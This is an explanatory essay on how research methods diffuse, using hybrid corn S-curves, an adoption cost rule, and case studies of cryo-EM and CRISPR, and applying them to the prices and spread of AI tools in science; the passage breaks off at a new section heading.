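# Will Software-Delivered AI Tools Spread Through Science Faster Than Equipment-Based Techniques?

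## How research methods spread and how their speed is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a method through the researchers, laboratories and firms that could use it. It is usually much slower than invention. A technique can exist for years before most of the laboratories that would benefit from it adopt it, and until they do, it adds little to total scientific output. Hall and Khan (2003) argue in *Adoption of New Technology* that diffusion, more than invention, ultimately sets the pace of economic growth.

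Many of the AI tools now entering science are software-delivered, meaning that people download them or use them through a website or remote service, with no new physical apparatus. Examples are AlphaFold, a free program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, general AI systems that people use by writing to them in ordinary language. An equipment-based technique, such as electron microscopy, requires an instrument, materials or bench work at the place of use. If the usual delay in adopting a new method comes mostly from buying and installing apparatus, software should avoid most of it, and forecasts of research output that assume the old delays will be too low. Software will avoid much less of the delay if it comes mostly from learning, checking and waiting for data and experiments.

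Many tools fall between software and equipment. A program that interprets electron-microscope images takes minutes to download but is useless to a laboratory without such images. The simplest treatment is to class the program as software and the microscope as a complement, meaning something else the method needs before it yields results. The same program is then cheap to adopt for a laboratory that already owns the microscope and expensive for one that doesn't.

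### The S-shaped curve

The standard way of describing diffusion comes from *Hybrid Corn*, in which the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) plotted the share of each US state's corn land planted with hybrid seed, year by year. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than the ordinary seed American farmers had been planting. In almost every state, the share followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. In Iowa it rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940.

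He fitted the same type of curve, the logistic, to 31 states and 132 smaller districts. In a slightly rearranged notation it is:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here t is the date in years, and share(t) is the fraction of potential users (for Griliches, of corn acreage) that has switched by then. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread levels off. The midpoint m is the date when the share reaches half of K, and b is the speed. The share grows at the rate b × share × (1 − share/K), so growth is slow when there are few users to build on and again when few potential users remain.

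The time a method takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling depends only on b. Setting share(t) to 0.1K gives exp(−b(t − m)) = 9, so the curve reaches 10 percent of the ceiling ln(9)/b years before the midpoint. By symmetry, it reaches 90 percent ln(9)/b years after the midpoint. The rise therefore takes 2 × ln(9)/b, or about 4.39/b years, which is 8.8 years at b = 0.5 and 2.9 years at b = 1.5.

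A logistic curve approaches zero as it goes back in time but never reaches it, so Griliches dated the start in each place from the year the curve passed 10 percent of its ceiling. In four of his states, start, speed and ceiling are only loosely related. The durations follow from his values of b.

| State | Start | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
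| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

Tennessee started five years before Alabama, but the two fitted curves reach 90 percent of their ceilings within about a year of each other. Whether Tennessee was faster therefore depends on whether speed is measured by the start date or by the time from the start to 90 percent of the ceiling.

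Griliches also found that the three numbers had different causes. The starting date depended mostly on supply. A hybrid bred for Iowa did poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each locality (he called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing"), and seed companies went first to the places with the densest market. Southern farmers started late because nobody offered them a satisfactory hybrid before the mid-1940s. The speed depended on how much farmers gained. Griliches (1960) explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that the percentage improvement was about the same everywhere, so farmers with already high yields gained more bushels and switched faster. The ceiling depended on how many farmers stood to gain at all. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land,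 and its share settled at about 30 to 60 percent.

The distinction between availability and acceptance also applies to research tools. If a general method must be adapted separately for each field, as hybrid corn was for each region, a field's late start is not evidence that its scientists are reluctant.

Griliches used the curve only to summarize his data, and he did so with hindsight. To find each ceiling, he tried different values of K until the points fell on a straight line on logistic graph paper. This method works only after the curve has begun to bend. Before that, curves with very different ceilings can fit the same data. For example, two hypothetical tools might both have b = 1, one with a ceiling of 30 percent and a midpoint in year 4, and the other with a ceiling of 100 percent and a midpoint in year 5.2. In years 0, 1 and 2, adoption would be 0.5, 1.4 and 3.6 percent for the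 first tool, and 0.5, 1.5 and 3.9 percent for the second. No survey of scientists could tell them apart in those years, but by year 10 the first would be at 30 percent and the second at 99 percent.

Forecasters disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) repeats the long-standing warning that partial early data do not pin down the parameters of an adoption curve. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, adds that analysts are especially prone to overconfident curve-fitting while a technology is in its formative phase. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, are more optimistic. They studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the S-curves had remarkably similar shapes and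 that a suitable model typically forecasts to within a factor of two, even from 5 percent diffusion. But an error of that size could mean predicting that half of all laboratories will adopt a tool when all of them will. Their sample also presumably leaves out technologies that stalled early, and stalling is the risk one would most like to estimate for a new tool.

### When adoption pays

David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, points out that the hybrid corn study did not explain why users don't all switch at once. Economists have since offered two main explanations. In the contagion account, which Edwin Mansfield developed in the 1960s, potential users are much alike and would all benefit from the method, but they hear about it from one another, which takes time. In the threshold account, which David developed, everyone may know about the method from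 the start, but users differ, and at first it is worth adopting for only some of them.

David's example was the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper was a large fixed expense that saved a little labour on every acre of grain, so it paid only on farms above a certain acreage. Smaller farms began buying reapers when wages rose relative to the cost of the machine and when McCormick improved his design. Farmers who had not bought one may have calculated that it would not pay for itself, rather than being ignorant or stubborn.

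A laboratory can do a similar sum. Adoption, one laboratory's move to regular use of a method, pays when

N(g − v) > F + L + C

N is the number of projects on which the laboratory expects to use the method, g is the gain per project, and the checking cost v is what the laboratory spends on each project checking that it can rely on the output. The one-off costs are the purchase cost F of obtaining and installing the method, the learning cost L of becoming competent with it, and the cost C of any complements the laboratory lacks. Dividing the total one-off cost by the net gain per project gives the break-even number of projects, (F + L + C)/(g − v).

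The figures below are invented, in thousands of dollars, and serve only to show how the rule behaves.

| | F | L | C | g | v | Projects needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 50 | 5 | 56 |
| Software tool | 2 | 5 | 300 | 50 | 25 | 13 |
| Same software, complements already in place | 2 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 1 |

The instrument costs 2,500 to set up and returns 45 per project, so it recovers its cost on the 56th project. The software tool costs 307 and recovers that on the 13th project, even though it returns only 25 per project because its output takes more checking. A laboratory that already has the data, staff and experimental capacity the tool needs spends only 7 and recovers it on the first project.

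The software's price hardly matters in this example. Even if it were free, the break-even point would still be 13 projects, because nearly all of the 307 is spent on complements. Halving the cost of complements would lower it to 7. Checking matters more because it reduces the gain from every project. If v rose from 25 to 45, the software would need 62 projects to break even, more than the instrument needs, and if v reached 50 it would never break even. A tool that is nearly free to copy can therefore still not be worth adopting for most of the laboratories that could download it.

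Evidence from other technologies suggests that complements often cost more than the technology itself. David notes that to get the full yield from hybrid corn, a farmer might need fertiliser tanks, new wells, weed control and enough credit to survive a failed harvest. In *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*, Nelles, Salihu and colleagues similarly concluded from nine case studies of past and present technologies that the cost of a technology is different from the cost to a business of integrating it.

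The rule also connects to the S-curve. Suppose laboratories differ in N, with many small ones and a few large ones, and suppose the break-even number falls by a steady percentage each year as the method gets cheaper and easier. The largest laboratories adopt first, then the crowded middle, then the stragglers. David shows that if N follows a particular bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) the result is exactly a logistic curve, with

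b = γλ

where λ is the yearly rate at which the threshold falls and γ measures how alike the laboratories are. With γ = 2, a threshold falling at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year gives b = 0.5, and one falling at 75 percent a year gives b = 1.5. Contagion produces a logistic curve as well, so the shape alone cannot reveal which process is at work.

An instrument's threshold falls gradually as manufacturers improve the instrument, but a free software tool may have a low threshold on the day it is released. On the threshold account, everyone for whom the tool is worthwhile should then adopt it at once, so adoption should jump rather than follow an S-curve. If a free tool still spreads slowly, the reason must be that news of it travels slowly, that people need time to learn and trust it, or that its complements become affordable only gradually.

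The rule simplifies the timing of adoption, which matters for tools that change quickly. Hall and Khan stress that the choice is between adopting now and adopting later. A laboratory can recover little of the money and time it initially spends on a tool, and the benefits are uncertain, so it can be sensible to wait until the gain is comfortably above that initial spending. When software is cheap, F gives a laboratory little reason to wait. But the laboratory may have good reason to wait before spending months on training, or before building a data pipeline around a tool that next year's version could make obsolete.

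### Four meanings of "faster"

Adoption lag is the time between a method's first availability and its use by a given user or a given share of users. The term covers at least four different quantities, depending on what counts as use.

The earliest event is first trial, when somebody runs the tool once to see what it does. Regular use comes next, and this is what the adoption rule describes. Methodological use follows, when a published paper relies on the tool as part of its method. The effect on results comes last, when laboratories with the tool produce more or better findings than they would have without it. Each of these can follow its own S-curve, with its own starting date, speed and ceiling.

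Different measures of adoption can give very different results. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. Most began with a small fraction, and first-time users planted larger shares only very late in the seed's spread. The proportion of farmers who had tried hybrid seed was therefore well above the proportion of corn land planted with it.

Software has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999) compares when firms acquired three kinds of programming tool with when they started using them. All three had a significant "assimilation gap" between acquisition and use. The gap was moderate for relational databases and high-level programming languages, and very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering tools, which were meant to automate parts of software development. A forecast based on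 purchases of those tools would have greatly overestimated how widely firms used them.

In the invented figures above, trying the software costs a laboratory at most 7, whereas putting it to full use costs 307. A laboratory can't try the instrument as cheaply unless it borrows one from a neighbour, because most of the expense comes before the first measurement. Comparing the two by first trial will therefore favour software more than the difference in eventual use would justify.

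Surveys and usage logs record reported use, which may mean anything from a single trial to daily reliance, depending on the question. Counts of published papers capture methodological use, but with a delay for research and publication. Measured adoption also depends on the denominator, since a tool for predicting protein structures could reach every laboratory that needs one and still look marginal as a share of all scientists. David points out that combining all the states in Griliches's data into one national curve would have made the spread look much more gradual than it was in most states, because they started at different times. A single curve for science would mislead in the same way if its fields started years apart.

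An effect on results is the hardest to observe and the most relevant to total output. It can lag behind all the other measures, or never appear, if the tool speeds up one step of a project but not the bottleneck.

### How long ideas take to travel without apparatus

New knowledge takes time to spread even when there is nothing to buy or install. A published finding is easy to obtain, and researchers have strong reasons to keep up with their field. The time a finding takes to appear in other people's papers is a rough baseline for how quickly knowledge spreads without equipment.

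Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured that time with about 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities and 230,000 from 200 large firms, published between 1981 and 1999. They modelled the chance that a paper receives a citation L years after publication as proportional to

exp(−β₁L) × (1 − exp(−β₂L))

The first factor falls as the paper ages, and the second rises as news of the paper spreads. Because β₂ is tiny in their estimates, the chance peaks at about 1/β₁ years. For chemistry, β₁ was 0.351, which puts the peak at 2.85 years.

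Across six large fields, citations between universities peaked after an average of 3.1 years. Citations by firms to universities peaked after 3.0 years, and citations between firms after 3.3. Patent citations for the same firms, measured with the same method, peaked after 4.8 years. Distance made little difference. The average lag is about twice as long as the time to the peak because some papers continue to be cited for many years. This fits the 6-year average that Adams and Clemmons (2013) reported in a later article with the same title, where they also found longer lags for more complex papers.

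Much of the three years is the time it takes to finish and publish papers, rather than the time it takes ideas to spread. Citations to papers from the researchers' own university peaked after 1.8 years, and Adams and colleagues attribute the difference largely to journal publication delays, which researchers at the same university can bypass by talking to each other. The 1.8 years still includes the time the citing researchers needed to finish and publish their own work. A tool that every laboratory began using on the day of its release would therefore probably take a year or two to appear in many papers.

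Citing a paper is an imperfect proxy for using its method. Authors cite some papers only in passing and sometimes cite others to refute them, and some of the cited work must have described techniques that needed equipment. Fields that need less apparatus also don't necessarily have shorter delays. The peak came after 1.75 years in physics and after 4.25 in computer science, which was the slowest of the six fields even though it has the least to install. Slow reviewing at computer science journals accounts for part of that delay.

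## What slows instruments and laboratory techniques, and why some spread quickly

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) is one of the most expensive techniques that biologists have widely adopted. They freeze a solution of protein molecules into a thin film of ice, photograph many thousands of the molecules with a beam of electrons, and use a computer to combine the pictures into a three-dimensional structure. *Best practice* (Meng, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to 1984, but for almost thirty years the pictures were usually too blurred to reveal the positions of atoms. In the early 2010s manufacturers began selling cameras that detect electrons directly, and the pictures became much sharper.

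The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, released 67 structures from electron microscopy in 2012. The yearly number then rose to 119, 192, 216 and, in 2016, 412, doubling about every 18 months on average, according to *PDB Statistics* from RCSB PDB, the archive's American partner. The archive held 1,378 such structures at the end of 2016 and 36,302 in August 2026, according to EMDataResource's *EMDR Statistics Page for Early EM Structures*. In 2025 scientists deposited 20,974 structures of all kinds, and RCSB PDB attributes 45.3 percent, or about 9,500, to electron microscopy. Deposits run somewhat ahead of releases because most depositors ask the archive to hold their structures until their paper is out.

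Cryo-EM took three decades to catch on if measured from 1984, but it took off almost at once after the new cameras arrived. The later date seems a fairer starting point for judging how quickly it spread, because before the cameras the gain per project was too small for most laboratories to want a microscope at any price. The delay before 2012 was mostly in inventing the technology, rather than in laboratories adopting it.

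The counts also measure structures, and a few busy microscopes can produce many of them. *Challenges ahead Electron Microscopy for Structural Biology* (Sorzano and Carazo, 2017) reports that the main manufacturer had received a little over 100 orders for high-end microscopes by the summer of 2016. Most laboratories that wanted structures presumably used someone else's instrument.

### From grant application to usable data

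Montana State University budgeted $3.46 million for an economical cryo-EM facility, before any building work, according to *A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility* (Gauvin, Findlay and colleagues, 2026). The budget covered the microscope and its camera, a second-hand smaller microscope, a freezing robot and three years of servicing. The National Science Foundation, which required matching funds, paid part, and a charitable trust and the university paid the rest. *Cryo-electron microscopy*, written by the scientists behind a shared Scottish facility, estimates that a top-end microscope with one supporting instrument costs at least £6 million to set up and £500,000 a year to run. Four universities joined together to afford the Scottish facility.

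All of the initial spending counts as F, the purchase cost, but instruments tend to incur F more than once. For example, the University of Colorado applied for $1.43 million to fit its existing microscope with a new filter and detector, according to NIH RePORTER's *Talos Arctica Electron Microscope Imaging System Upgrade*.

Building work is also part of F, and can take longer than anything else. Montana State ordered its microscope in 2019, rebuilt the rooms in 2020 and installed the equipment in early 2021. Stray magnetic fields distort the image, so the builders removed the heating, wiring and lights from the microscope room and moved the controls outside. The university also had to shrink and relocate its crystallography laboratory to make space. At the Van Andel Institute in Michigan, where Meng and colleagues work, the largest microscope stands on its own concrete slab in a room whose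 temperature varies by less than 0.3°C over a day. The University of Utah won $2.5 million for a microscope while the building that would house it was still under construction (University of Utah, 2017).

These delays vary a good deal between institutions, even for the same microscope. The NIEHS (2017), a US federal health institute, bought a Talos Arctica, as Montana State did, but took nine months from planning to installation, against about two years in Montana. It started planning in September 2016, began renovating in December, took delivery in March and finished installing the microscope in June 2017. The pandemic accounts for some of the difference, and a federal institute presumably didn't have to raise the money from outside donors.

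Adopters also need experienced staff. Sorzano and Carazo observed that job offers for leading microscopy groups and running facilities had "exploded" by 2017, so such people must have been hard to find. Montana State promised in its grant proposal to hire a professor with cryo-EM expertise, and it also needed a facility manager. In the adoption rule, hiring these people is part of C, the cost of complements.

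Training users counts as L, the learning cost. A newcomer at Van Andel spends 40 hours on the simplest of three microscopes and passes a test before starting on the second. The institute doesn't train users on the third, and its staff do the alignment and quality checks. Those checks and the test image staff take before each session are a small example of v, the checking cost on every project.

The rule has no separate term for waiting, but a queue limits N, the number of projects that a laboratory can put through in a given period. At Montana State, which serves about 25 academic users a year, the wait is between a few days and two weeks. Waits can be much longer where demand is high, often because samples are hard to prepare. Penn State's *HEI*, a proposal for a second microscope, describes the first, then a year old, as "overwhelmed with samples, most of which are not ready for data collection".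 Proteins clump, fall apart or freeze in ice that is too thick, and a good sample can take many attempts. NIEHS used its microscope almost entirely for such attempts during the first eight weeks. The ability to prepare samples is another complement that a laboratory has to acquire, whether or not it owns a microscope.

Montana State's instrument produced a good structure of a standard test protein soon after installation. The facility's first research project, on a protein that stores iron, was published in 2025, six years after the university ordered the instrument. Much of that time was spent on the biology, since the paper combined several structures to explain how the protein works. At Van Andel, where everything was already in place, one team took six months to start a project and publish the structure of an ion channel. So most of the delay for a new facility comes before routine use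 begins, in F and C.

Institutions can share F. If 25 users divide Montana State's $3.46 million over ten years, each pays about $14,000 a year before running costs. *Public archives for biological image data* (2018) puts the cost of running one cryo-EM facility at an estimated £4,000 a day. At that rate, a typical 48-hour session at Van Andel would cost about £8,000. Governments have gone further and made access free. The US National Institutes of Health planned to spend about $128 million over six years on three national centres, according to NCCAT, the one in New York, where academic users pay nothing to collect data.

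Even when access to an instrument is free, users must still prepare their own samples. *CM01* describes a microscope that the European Synchrotron in Grenoble opened to visiting scientists. Demand soared, but a shortage of equipment for preparing and screening samples remained a bottleneck, particularly for smaller laboratories.

Cheaper microscopes have also helped, but gradually, as the threshold account of diffusion would predict. Gauvin and colleagues found only three reports between 2017 and 2019 of mid-priced microscopes like theirs resolving non-viral structures to better than 3 ångströms (fairly fine detail). A search of the archive in February 2026 returned 439 comparable structures. Gauvin and colleagues add that such microscopes remain heavily underused.

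### Bench techniques that need little capital

Three other techniques changed biology over the same half century. DNA sequencing determines the order of the chemical letters in a piece of DNA. The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times by repeatedly heating and cooling it with an enzyme. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. All three need bench work, but their start-up costs differ greatly.

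| Technique | Introduced | Cost of starting | Best available measure of spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryo-EM | 1984; sharp images from the early 2010s | About $3.5 million before building work, or £6 million for a top-end facility | 67 structures released in 2012, 412 in 2016; about 9,500 deposited in 2025 |
| DNA sequencing | 1977 | Gels and chemicals at first; roughly $100,000 for an automated machine in the late 1980s | DNA letters in the public archive GenBank doubled about every 18 months from 1982 |
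| PCR | 1985 | Water baths and chemicals; soon afterwards a benchtop machine costing thousands of dollars | No reliable count of users |
| CRISPR | 2012 | $65 for each piece of DNA carrying the tool | 0.1% of orders at the main academic supplier in 2012, about 18% in 2015; 3,400 laboratories supplied by mid-2018 |

The last column can't be used to rank the four by speed. Counts of structures and DNA letters measure output, which rises when machines get faster even if no new laboratory adopts the technique. Cryo-EM structures and GenBank both doubled about every 18 months for a time, but sequencing machines became thousands of times more productive while GenBank grew, so we can learn little from the matching rates about how the number of users grew. The CRISPR percentages are shares of one supplier's sales, and they miss some use because a laboratory can grow more of the DNA in bacteria instead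 of reordering it. None of the measures gives the share of potential users who have adopted a technique, which an S-curve requires.

The evidence that PCR spread quickly is mostly its reputation. *Science* magazine chose the PCR enzyme as its first Molecule of the Year in 1989, four years after the first paper. In *Running with (CRISPR) Scissors*, Zyontz (2019) quotes the geneticist John Schimenti, who named PCR and CRISPR as the two huge developments he had seen in his career. Publication counts provide firmer evidence for CRISPR. Zyontz found more than 4,500 CRISPR-related articles in the medical database PubMed between June 2012 and December 2016.

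Physical techniques can therefore spread quickly. PCR and CRISPR required manual work, chemicals and living cells, but a molecular biology laboratory already had the freezers, incubators and trained staff. Its F was small, and it had paid most of C years earlier. The gain was also large. Zyontz cites a mouse model of lung cancer that one person made with CRISPR in four months, when earlier methods would have taken a large team about a decade. Cryo-EM spread more slowly because a laboratory needed millions of dollars, a special room, staff who were hard to find and a new way of preparing samples before it could get its first result.

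Sequencing is an intermediate case, and for many users it became a service. As machines grew more productive and more expensive, laboratories that could not justify buying one sent their samples to a centre that had. They still had to collect and prepare the DNA and interpret the results. A fair comparison with software should include PCR and CRISPR as well as microscopes, since software may spread faster than cryo-EM only because it needs less capital.

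### CRISPR at $65

CRISPR comes close to a natural experiment in which the purchase cost is removed but other barriers to adoption remain. Its developers published the tool between June 2012 and January 2013 and gave copies to Addgene, a non-profit that stores and distributes biological materials. The copies are plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry the instructions for the tool into a cell. Any academic laboratory could order one for $65, a price Addgene had not changed since 2004. Addgene also spared laboratories from negotiating a transfer agreement with the inventors, which can itself delay access. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the developers, said his group "wouldn't have time to do science" if it answered every request.

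Thompson and Zyontz (2017), in *Who Tries (and Who Succeeds) in Staying at the Forefront of Science*, matched Addgene's orders to the publication records of American scientists. According to the innovation-law blog Written Description, 1.81 percent of the 164,993 authors who published in genetic engineering ordered CRISPR tools between 2012 and 2014, and 11.3 percent of those who ordered went on to publish with them. That is about 3,000 people who ordered and 340 who published, or one in nine. Publication understates use, since some experiments take years to be published and others never are. Even so, orders overstated use by a wide margin, as purchases of programming tools did.

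Scientists of similar standing were equally likely to order CRISPR plasmids wherever in the United States they worked, but their location affected how likely they were to succeed with them. Scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Zhang's group had edited mammalian cells, were more likely to publish a paper on mammals after ordering, and those in places that specialised in bacterial CRISPR had a similar advantage with bacteria. Thompson and Zyontz conclude that plasmids gave scientists access to the tool, but that some of the know-how was unwritten and still passed from person to person.

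Many of the adopters were newcomers. *Making the cut*, a doctoral thesis (Zyontz, 2019), found that scientists working on mammalian cells became a larger share of the field after CRISPR arrived, perhaps mostly because new authors entered. This complicates the idea of a fixed ceiling on adoption, because a tool that makes a field easier can increase the number of potential users. A forecast based on the field as it was before the tool will then be too low.

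CRISPR also reached different diseases at different times. The first paper applying it to HIV appeared in August 2013, 14 months after the tool's introduction. The first on muscular dystrophy took 25 months and the first on Huntington's disease took 55. The plasmid cost the same in every case, but researchers working on the latter two diseases lacked a complement to it, a way to deliver the tool to the affected cells. HIV infects blood cells, which scientists can take out of the body, edit in a dish and put back. They have to edit muscle and brain cells inside the living animal, and the tool was too large for the usual means of delivery.

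Zyontz used this variation to study when teams needed outside help. In *Running with (CRISPR) Scissors*, she collected 611 papers from 2013 to 2016 that applied CRISPR to one of 228 human diseases. She classed authors as outside tool specialists if they had published on CRISPR before publishing anything on the disease, and a disease as difficult if scientists could not edit its cells outside the body. On average, outside specialists made up 33 percent of authors for difficult diseases and 22 percent for easy ones.

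Two of her cases illustrate the difference. The HIV paper came from four researchers at a Kyoto University laboratory who knew the virus but had no CRISPR experience. They ordered the plasmid and adapted it on their own. At Duke University, Charles Gersbach's group was trying to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy in mice but could not get CRISPR into the nuclei of the muscle cells. The group brought in Zhang, and together they found a new way to deliver it.

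For difficult diseases, the need for specialists grew even after somebody in the field had learned the method. Outside specialists made up 33 percent of authors on the first CRISPR paper about a difficult disease and 47 percent on papers more than two years later. For easy diseases, the share stayed between 21 and 24 percent. Zyontz suggests that the work got harder, as when muscular dystrophy researchers moved from mice to dogs. If she is right, L is not quite the one-off that the adoption rule assumes, because a team may incur part of it again whenever it takes on a harder problem.

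Her evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Teams working on difficult diseases had almost the same average number of specialists as teams working on easy ones, 1.7 and 1.6. Specialists made up a larger share of the teams on difficult diseases mainly because those teams were smaller, with 5.3 authors on average instead of 7.5. She also measures difficulty by whether the affected cells multiply. When she includes both measures, cells that can't be edited outside the body raise the specialists' share by about 15 percentage points, but cells that don't multiply lower it by about the same amount. Nerve cells have both problems, so the two effects nearly cancel in what should be the hardest cases. Perhaps specialists preferred problems that were difficult but looked solvable. The study also includes only teams that published, so it doesn't measure how many gave up because they lacked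 a specialist.

Shepard reports in *CRISPR Deposits, Distributions, and Other Stats* that scientists in more than 100 countries requested CRISPR plasmids 326,557 times between 2012 and 2025, and that the yearly number of requests is no longer rising. This is consistent with CRISPR use nearing its maximum about a decade after the technique was introduced, though the number of users could still be growing if many already have their own supply and don't need to order.

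### Putting the know-how in the box

A supplier can reduce how much users must learn by building more of the know-how into the product. Zyontz gives the example of Stata, a statistics program. Its earliest versions could run a standard regression, but users had to program more advanced models themselves. Later versions included those models, and people without much statistical training could use them. Early Stata was a software-delivered tool with a high L, and years of work by users and developers lowered it.

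Commercial kits did the same for a laboratory technique. Since the 1970s biologists had been able to change chosen letters in a gene through site-directed mutagenesis, but the procedure was laborious. In 1988 companies began selling kits with tested materials and step-by-step instructions. Hu and Van den Bulte (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Status Effects in New Product Adoption*, studied which scientists adopted the kits first. Price probably mattered little to these scientists because, as Knowledge at Wharton notes, they did not pay for the kits themselves.

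The study followed 8,259 life scientists around the world from 1988 to 1997, according to *Mid-level scientists most likely to use new research tools, study says* (2014), the publisher's summary. It measured their status by citations and, separately, by how central they were in the network of collaborations. On both measures, scientists in the middle adopted first. Those ranked between the top 30 and 40 percent by citations had about 50 percent higher odds of starting to use a kit than those in the bottom tenth, and about twice the odds of those in the top tenth.

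Hu and Van den Bulte explain this by ambition and anxiety. Scientists in the middle can rise or fall, while those at the bottom expect little from trying and those at the top see little need to try. The adoption rule suggests that leading laboratories may also have gained less from a kit because they had already mastered the laborious version. Both explanations could be true, and the published odds don't distinguish between them.

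Personal contact mattered even for a product that came with full instructions. Scientists in the middle were also the most likely to follow a former collaborator who had adopted a kit, with odds about twice those at either extreme. The most eminent scientists had the greatest influence on their peers but were slower to switch. Judging the kits' early progress by the most-cited laboratories would therefore have underestimated it.

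## What cheap copying, plain-language use and cloud delivery remove

Addgene's $65 plasmids removed most of the purchase cost of CRISPR, and mutagenesis kits made it easier to learn to alter genes. AI tools can lower both the purchase cost, F, and the learning cost, L, at once, which is the main reason to expect them to spread faster. Cheap copying lowers F because a developer can supply one more laboratory for very little. Plain-language use lowers L because users describe a task instead of programming it. With cloud delivery, the tool runs on the provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so they spend less on installation, which is part of F, and on computing equipment, which is part of C, the cost of complements.

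A tool can have one of these advantages without the others. A free statistics package is cheap to copy, but users must still learn it and run it on their own machines. None of the three advantages does much to reduce the need for samples and experiments or the cost of checking results.

### The price of one more user

Building a leading language model is extremely expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and that covers both training models and running them for customers. If building a model costs D, serving one user costs c and there are n users, the average cost per user is

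D/n + c

For a cryo-electron microscope, c is millions of dollars, because the manufacturer has to build another instrument. For a program that people download, c is close to zero. A language model on a provider's computers falls in between. Copying it costs almost nothing, but every answer takes time on expensive chips, so c depends on how much the user asks for.

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model open to the general public, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). That is 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra, a rival model from OpenAI, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra vs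 GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) lists OpenAI's early September prices for Astra and the cheaper Sol.

The last two columns of the table show what two hypothetical jobs would cost at those prices. The summary uses 13,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. The long analysis uses 10 million tokens of input and 200,000 of output, and is done by a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs analysis code by itself over many steps.

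| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Summary of a 10,000-word paper | Long analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $0.09 | $44 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.18 | $88 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.23 | $110 |

The analysis needs so much input because an agent rereads most of the same material at every step. OpenAI charges only $1 per million tokens for repeated input to Astra, so if nine tenths of the input were repeated, the analysis would cost about $29. Even $110 is far less than the cost of a 48-hour session on a cryo-electron microscope, which is roughly £8,000.

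These prices are also falling for any fixed level of performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, falls about 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), estimates the fall at about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That is about four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

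Roodman and Bye's best-known example overstates how fast AI prices usually fall. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold fall, or roughly 80-fold a year. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later.

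*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fell more slowly, by an average of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes much of the recent progress on benchmarks to more expensive models. A laboratory benefits fully from falling prices only if it keeps doing the same task, such as extracting measurements from published papers. One that always uses the best available model saves much less. Moving from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, for example, saved it 20 percent.

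In the threshold account of diffusion, if price were the only obstacle, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would mean a continuous rate λ of ln(13), or 2.56. With γ = 2, the speed b would be 5.1, and adoption would go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in about ten months. But price is rarely the only obstacle, and in the earlier invented example, making the software free would not have changed the break-even point.

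Some uses are still expensive. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples to suit a particular task, takes computing time, suitable examples and someone who can tell whether it has worked. Large analyses also need a lot of computing power, whoever writes the code. Claude Science, an app that Anthropic released for researchers in June 2026, requires a paid plan, and its large jobs run on the laboratory's own cluster or on a rented account with Modal, a cloud company, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). Anthropic offered up to 50 projects as much as $30,000 each in credits for three months' work, so it evidently expected some laboratories could spend around $10,000 a month.

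Providers sometimes run short of computing capacity too. Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge separately for it until supply caught up with demand. A copied program doesn't run out in this way. The shortage may ease, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand is also growing.

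When a laboratory pays for AI by use, the price reduces the gain from each project instead of adding to F, and the laboratory can stop paying if it is disappointed. Hall and Khan argue that adopters have reason to wait because they can't recover their initial spending. That reason applies less to rented AI than to a microscope.

### Asking instead of programming

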